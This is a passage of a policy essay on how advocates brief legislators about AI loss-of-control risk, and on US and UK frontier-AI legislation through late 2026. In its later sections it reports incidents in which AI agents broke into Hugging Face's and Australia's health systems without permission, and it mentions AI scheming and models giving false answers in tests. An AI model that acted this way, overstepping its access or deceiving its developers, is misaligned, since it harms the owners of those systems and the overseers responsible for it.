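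ControlAI's full program in 2025 was much longer. García Martínez listed a new regulator, a license to train any model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (the threshold in the EU's AI Act), licenses for large cloud computing providers and some application developers, and several prohibitions. Few listeners would remember all of this after 45 minutes. ControlAI has since concentrated on prohibiting superintelligence and, like Orpheus, has learned to bring legal text. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament.

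Volunteers use a shorter version, *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a card for meetings with American legislators. It divides 30 minutes into an opening, the experts' warnings, the main concepts, solutions and finally questions. The card advises briefers to listen but allots no time for that until minute 22, by which point they may have spent 15 minutes answering objections the listener doesn't have. It then lists three requests, including a classified briefing and an international treaty. The card mistakenly describes García Martínez's 140 briefings as congressional, which may make volunteers overconfident that the method works in Congress.

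### Objections and replies

Many parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger of AI to attract investment. García Martínez thinks this is a fair concern, but replies that scientists without such an interest have given the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to criticize their companies. This answers the charge of hype by showing that many of the warnings are sincere, though it doesn't show that they are correct.

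One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company was developing a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests testing this unexamined assumption by asking whether boards always prevent harm, and finds that most people soon see they don't. But a listener could answer that boards usually stop the disasters they can foresee. The better reply is that the board may not be able to tell that a system is dangerous, because the company's own engineers can't, and may fear losing to a less cautious competitor.

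The cheat sheet's reply to the same objection is that OpenAI's board tried to slow down and lost within days. This presumably refers to November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within the week. The board said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it, so a staffer who remembers the episode could notice that the briefer is overstating it.

Another common misconception is that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. García Martínez replies that it only needs to work out that doing what its developers want isn't the best way to achieve its goals. Similarly, a chess program defends its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, and nobody thinks the program is afraid. She sometimes clears up the misconception before anyone raises it, because it can distract someone for the whole meeting.

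Some listeners are defeatist. They ask how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they can't even remove videos of suicides from social media. García Martínez agrees that governments have failed at this, but concludes that they should act before a technology is released because they can't uninvent it afterwards. That is a reason not to delay, but it doesn't explain why governments that can't remove the videos would succeed at the harder task of managing AI.

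Staffers often asked Orpheus how the United States could regulate AI without losing to China. The usual answer is that no country wins if anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. That persuades only people who already accept the argument about loss of control. Others see the prospect of a Chinese superintelligence as a strong reason to build an American one first. A briefer who hears the question in the first five minutes should probably explain how models are trained before answering.

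The worst reply on the cheat sheet is to the objection that experts disagree. According to that reply, they disagree only about how large and how near the risk is, and even the lowest estimates are 10 percent. Yet prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun have publicly dismissed the fear of extinction. A staffer can find this out with one search and may then doubt the rest of the briefing. A better answer is that the disagreement is real, but people plan for many disasters on which experts disagree.

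### Whether to begin with extinction

García Martínez and Orpheus both told listeners that experts feared extinction, but only García Martínez regularly spent much of the meeting explaining how it could happen. She names extinction in the first minutes, asks people to sign a statement that includes the word, and thinks that when briefers believe in the risk, hiding it helps no one. Orpheus told staffers that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. He referred to the extinction statement once it came out, but he rarely emphasized loss of control or superintelligence and listed them among other threats.

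A list of dangers is easier for a legislator because it includes some she already accepts, such as fraud or biological weapons, and she can choose one that fits her committee. It also protects the briefer's reputation. Orpheus thought that some advocates in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct. Research on the public partly supports caution, since messages about extinction ranked last in one test and famous names did not convince conservatives in another.

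Ted Lieu's response to AI risk arguments is a reason for briefers to be specific, whichever danger they raise first. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. A year later, as co-chair of a House task force on AI, he told a reporter that fear of the most advanced models wasn't enough for him to legislate, and that he would need to know what threat or harm Congress was trying to stop. A briefer can answer him by describing a nearer threat, or by explaining loss of control much better than anyone had explained it to him by then.

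The main argument for starting with extinction is that listeners tend to remember the most familiar risk on a list. In May 2023, Blumenthal read Altman a sentence about the end of humanity and took it to be about jobs. A legislator who leaves a meeting thinking about deepfakes may support a law against them, which would do nothing about loss of control. Briefers who emphasize different dangers to different people also risk losing their trust when those people talk to each other. García Martínez found that a member's background mattered more than their party, and she kept her message the same for everyone.

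Orpheus has since moved closer to her view. In the original interview he said he would emphasize loss of control more if he were starting again. In a comment on her first post, he wrote that understanding how this danger differs from those of other technologies matters more than hearing that AI has big risks. But his regret isn't evidence that the direct approach would have worked better in 2023, because he was briefing American staffers who had just discovered the subject, while she mostly met British politicians after two years of news about it.

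Legislators' remarks suggest that the two approaches may be converging in Washington. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing on competition with China at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable at which one congressman worried about federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots and another about fake pornography. A third, John McGuire of Virginia, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. His military concern was about a kind of loss of control, and a briefer could start there without mentioning extinction.

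ControlAI could settle much of this dispute by choosing its opening at random, in meetings as well as emails. With 100 first meetings for each opening, it would have a good chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in the share who sign, though it could easily miss a smaller one.

### Briefers with other aims

Legislators hear from companies far more often than from ControlAI. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 meetings on AI between UK ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry participants outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings are not public. But a member who has signed its statement will still find that ministers have heard mostly from the industry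 and its allies.

Industry briefings can lower concern. In 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, Jay Obernolte, said that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous. As with ControlAI's supporters, it is hard to know how much the briefings contributed. Companies also differ in their message. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a report that OpenAI contacted several congressional offices on 9 September 2026 and urged them to act on national safety requirements. A company has an interest in shaping a law it will be subject to, so staffers have reason to look closely at which requirements it proposes and omits.

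Technical experts who work inside an office have different incentives from outside advocates. Wagstaff's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026) draws on her time as AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024, after two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Booth, who worked for the Democratic side of the banking committee, begins *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* with the difference between legislation and regulation. An outside advocate can overlook that difference and ask a senator for something only an agency can do. An in-house adviser also remains available to answer the senator's later questions, such as those about an amendment.

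Universities and parliamentary libraries offer a third kind of briefing. Stanford's institute for AI research, Stanford HAI, teaches a course described in *HAI Policy Boot Camp*, and the House of Lords Library writes impartial briefings for peers. The Library's cautious description of loss of control is less memorable than a statement signed by famous people, but peers from every party can rely on it without suspecting an agenda. That may give it some of the influence that nonpartisan staffers had in the state legislature experiments. Because the Library is impartial, however, it can't tell worried peers which bill to support.

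## From attention to legislation, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), but neither the US Congress nor the UK Parliament had done so. Politicians in both countries were still listening to arguments about loss of control, and more of them in Washington were repeating those arguments in public than in 2023. Their proposals mostly failed at later stages, for reasons that explaining the risk more clearly would not have removed.

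### From accepting an argument to passing a law

A legislator who accepts a risk argument still has to decide that AI deserves her time more than housing or health care does. Her allies then have to agree on one text and find enough colleagues to support it, many of whom will want changes. The bill also needs time on the calendar, a majority in each chamber and, in the United States, the signature of a governor or the president. Most bills in the US Senate also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these steps, so a proposal with an even chance at each of four steps would become law one time in 16.

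A subject can dominate the news without becoming a legislative priority. On 15 September 2026, days after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso, the Republican whip, saw no solution ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House had only that week to act before leaving for the midterm elections.

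Congress has moved faster on AI harms that are easier to see, such as fake nudes and higher power bills, which people can understand without a theory of machine goals. The Take It Down Act, which targets people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, passed the House 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it the next month. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from data center costs (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

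### California's veto and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 was the first bill about catastrophic AI risk to reach a governor's desk. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote it to cover models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

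The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final text by 30 to 9. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have taken two thirds of each chamber, including 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48.

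Newsom rejected the bill even though he accepted much of the risk argument behind it. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The rules would have covered a large model that answered customers' questions but not a small one that helped run a power grid. His objection is reasonable if the danger comes from how people use a model. It is weaker for loss of control, where the main concern is what a model can do, because the amount of training is a rough guide to that. Nobody outside his office can say how far the companies' opposition influenced him.

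A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for disasters. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, with only one vote against it in the Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too.

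These laws mainly require companies to describe their precautions and then follow them, so a company with a poor plan can comply by carrying it out. They don't stop anyone from training a more powerful model. But the catastrophic risks that SB 53 requires companies to address include a model evading its developer's control, which a legislature would have been very unlikely to write into law in 2018.

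California has since moved partway back toward the bill Newsom vetoed. IAPP reports that in September 2026 he signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have a kill switch.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the provision was there and would have opposed it.

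Ted Cruz led the Senate effort to keep a version of the provision. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had asked Sam Altman about songwriters in 2023, negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz, then withdrew from it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision.

This vote makes senators look more united than they were. Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they had lost, so the total doesn't measure how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Opponents of the ban also had different motives. Blackburn was defending protections for children and for musicians' voices, Republican governors were defending their states' powers, and some groups were worried about catastrophic risk. Advocates of AI safety kept the state laws they wanted because many people who didn't share their main concern opposed the ban for other reasons.

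In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of regulation have been divided ever since over whether a federal law should override state laws. In the summer of 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the broadest bipartisan bill on frontier models. It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". But Roll Call reports that it would also block state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that turned some safety advocates and Democrats against it.

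Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill after the midterms so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan can win over Democrats by protecting strict state laws, but she may then lose Obernolte, the Republican who made the bill bipartisan. Both already accept that frontier models could cause a catastrophe, so briefing them on AI risk would not settle their disagreement over state laws.

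### Sympathetic members and no bill in Britain

The Labour Party won the British general election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By early 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for such rules. But the government's update on its AI work in September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

In Britain, the government decides how the House of Commons spends most of its time. Bills from ordinary members, such as the one Alex Sobel introduced to ban superintelligence, seldom pass unless ministers help them. A hundred sympathetic members and peers can ask questions and embarrass a minister, but they can't schedule a vote. The ministers with that power were meeting mostly with the AI industry. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed an AI bill to stay in line with the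 Trump administration.

A single determined legislator can accomplish more in California than in Britain. Wiener could bring a bill to a vote without the governor's agreement, have it vetoed, and return the next year with a version the governor would sign. Opponents can block a bill at many more points in the American system, but far more people can start one. Advocates in Britain may therefore gain more by persuading one minister than by persuading 50 ordinary members of Parliament.

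### When AI becomes a party issue

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines when American legislators divide by party over AI. The researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey from December 2021 to early 2022, just after Schiff and Schiff had tested emails to legislative offices. About 2 percent responded, or 129 legislators in 44 states. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, so it shows where the parties started.

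| State legislators' views, 2021–22 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks of AI are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer less formal oversight | 33% | 53% |

The parties mostly agreed that AI posed a problem but disagreed about the remedy. In a survey answered by about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support more government capacity and expertise in AI, and they thought it more important to listen to private companies. Eight percent of Republicans wanted the industry to regulate itself. Sixty-five percent of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties, but with so few respondents the survey could easily have missed a real gap of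 15 points. People who reply to a survey about AI may also care about it more than their colleagues do.

Jacobson and colleagues then followed four state laws through hearings and votes. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed that courts use software to predict defendants' behavior before trial only if it was shown to be free of bias. Opponents denied any racial bias or said that the bail system was worse. The sponsor dropped the requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see inside the "black box". The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

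Republican support for regulating AI in hiring weakened slightly in Illinois. In 2019, legislators from both parties agreed to require companies to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants they hired and rejected. One Republican called this "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against the amendment even though it included no means of enforcement.

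The other two laws came from Colorado. In 2021 the insurance industry fought civil rights and consumer groups over AI in insurance pricing, and legislators voted along party lines. A year later more Republicans supported limits on facial recognition in policing and schools. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor of that bill, while none had testified about insurance. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics may have helped, but Republicans may simply have been more willing to restrict police and schools than private insurers.

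Loss of control resembles Idaho's "black box" more than Colorado's insurance dispute, because it is a new problem on which neither party had a position to defend. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both warned of AI's dangers at the same Washington conference, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. But most of the remedies involve a stronger regulator, which the parties disagreed about even in 2021. The milder state laws on frontier AI also fit the pattern in Illinois, where legislators first agreed on disclosure and later argued about more demanding rules. Jacobson and colleagues examined only bills that passed, all on specific uses of AI, so their results are a guide to frontier AI legislation but not direct evidence about it.

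State politicians had also begun to divide by party on some AI issues before ChatGPT. Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that from 2018 to 2022 states under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws. Democrats were more supportive of consumer protection, but he found no clear party difference on bills to promote economic development.

### China and campaign money

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His objection to binding limits has stayed much the same. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever won superintelligence would win altogether, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wanted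 to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

Sanders and Bannon agree about the danger of AI but disagree about China. At the September conference, Sanders wanted a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and compared it with Reagan's nuclear agreements. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital. A bill that either required a treaty or banned all cooperation would lose the support of one of them.

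Fear of China has helped AI bills that restrict chip exports. After a scandal over links between the chip company Nvidia and China, both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding such restrictions to the annual defense bill, as Lau and colleagues report. In early December, the AI measure with the best chance of passing Congress was therefore one that restricted Chinese buyers. It could still help AI safety advocates, since slower Chinese progress would weaken the argument that America can't risk slowing down.

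Supporters of the industry and supporters of regulation both spent heavily on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network that favors light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates and 41 of them won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money worked better.

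The clearest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe him as buried by Big Tech's money. But Public First spent $15 million to support him, so money alone is a poor explanation for his defeat. Even if the $8 million campaign changed few votes, it could lead a state senator who hopes to run for Congress to sponsor a bill on some other subject. Nobody has measured that effect, and the November results may have reduced it, because Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law, both won House seats.

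Companies' own positions are harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. Its president, Greg Brockman, who had asked senators for research funding in 2016, helped finance Leading the Future. Brockman and his wife also gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller and colleagues. These positions can be consistent if OpenAI wants a single federal law milder than what some states might pass. When a company asks for regulation, legislators still have to find out which rules it wants.

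### Real incidents replace hypothetical ones

Until 2026, advocates mostly had to illustrate loss of control with thought experiments or with tests that researchers had set up. That April, Anthropic announced that it would limit a model called Mythos to selected customers because it appeared able to break into important computer systems. People in Washington had been discussing the announcement for about nine days when a House subcommittee held its roundtable on AI on 16 April. Many members worried openly about such announcements, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, said he didn't think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

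Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time and imagined the house on fire ten years later. Another member, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, instead praised a company that used AI to automate its factories, compared it to "Star Trek" and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Seeing a useful product made him enthusiastic, much as using ChatGPT did for the participants in the British experiment.

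Then, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission during a test. After the break-in, politicians can no longer raise two common objections to the argument about loss of control: that AI only waits for the next request, and that nobody has seen an AI system act against its developer's wishes outside a laboratory. The break-in doesn't settle the whole argument, because OpenAI regained control of the agents, and people who fear extinction are worried about systems that could stop their developers from doing so.

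The incident seems to have mattered to Ted Lieu, who had asked in 2024 what harm a law on advanced models would prevent. On 23 July 2026 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to keep a means of shutting them down. *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS that relays NBC News, describes the bill as a response to the break-in. Lieu had worried about uncontrolled AI since at least 2023, so the incident probably did more to give him a specific harm to legislate against than to change his mind.

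Josh Hawley saw the incident as further support for letting people sue AI companies, which he had already favored in 2023. He wrote to Altman with 16 questions about it and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". On 30 September he chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI", where he argued that AI developers, like other manufacturers, should pay for the harm their products cause. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified that agents work too fast for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

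### Warnings, incidents and personal use

In September Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the argument about extinction to a much larger audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems to their intended goals, publicly supported him and put the risk of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios noted that researchers may use such a number to express great uncertainty, while most people would refuse to board a plane with the same chance of crashing.

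Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing with Hinton and other experts on 16 September. Almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, said afterwards that even a 1 percent chance of disaster would be worth taking seriously, but that he didn't think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. Kennedy had his own kill-switch bill and asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. A single objection blocks a bill under that procedure, so the failure is little indication of how many senators would have voted for it.

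A week later Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that the ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as an ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Depending on the exact wording, this could include existing systems, since researchers have caught current models giving false answers in tests. Even people who take superintelligence seriously had not agreed on a proposal. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach".

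In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders explained why he believed the warnings. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He quoted Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Musk. He also cited incidents, and said that in one of them an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's health system.

The table shows the reasons that he and other members of Congress gave in 2026, or that people close to them reported.

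| Politicians | Main reason | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Warnings from researchers and company heads, supported by incidents | A ban on superintelligence and a pause |
| Lieu and Moran | The Hugging Face break-in | A means of shutting down advanced systems |
| Hawley | The Hugging Face break-in | Liability for developers |
| Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | The Hugging Face break-in | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling agents |
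| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Coxon's resignation, according to people who knew about their talks | A bipartisan safety bill |
| Bill Foster (Democrat) | What voters told him at home | A House select committee on AI |

None of these politicians cited their own use of a chatbot. In 2023 senators had described their experiments with ChatGPT, though they drew conclusions about elections and copyright. By 2026 a politician who wanted to argue that AI could escape human control had much better evidence than an odd answer from a chatbot. Using chatbots may still have helped politicians understand the news about agents, but these public statements can't show that. The statements also come from politicians who wanted Congress to act, and those who were unconvinced had less reason to explain their views.

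On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and compared it to global warming and the investigation of his links with Russia, according to Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*. This linked AI to two disputes on which most Republican voters already had an opinion. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself.

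Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". At Hawley's hearing the next day, Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major factor in their choice. That figure is not directly comparable with the 6 percent of voters who put AI among their top two issues in June, because a voter can call many things a major factor and the exit poll question combined AI with data centers.

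*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes AI's influence on key races to anger about data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants strong AI regulation, judges that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans. Members of Congress who owe their seats partly to this anger have good reason to legislate on electricity prices, but not necessarily on loss of control over AI.

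The new majority can bring bills to the floor, but ending debate in the Senate would take all 56 Democrats and four Republicans. Republican senators Hawley, Kennedy and Blackburn have already pressed for action on AI. Overriding a veto is much harder. If everyone votes, it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that to win that many, supporters might have to weaken a bill until it was hardly useful. He sees better prospects in measures that both parties already like, such as protection for employees who report dangers, and in attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass.

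Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in early December on which ideas should go into a final bill or whether it should override state laws. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

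More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In 2017, the founders of the first AI caucus tried to persuade colleagues that the technology was not evil. The new group plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.
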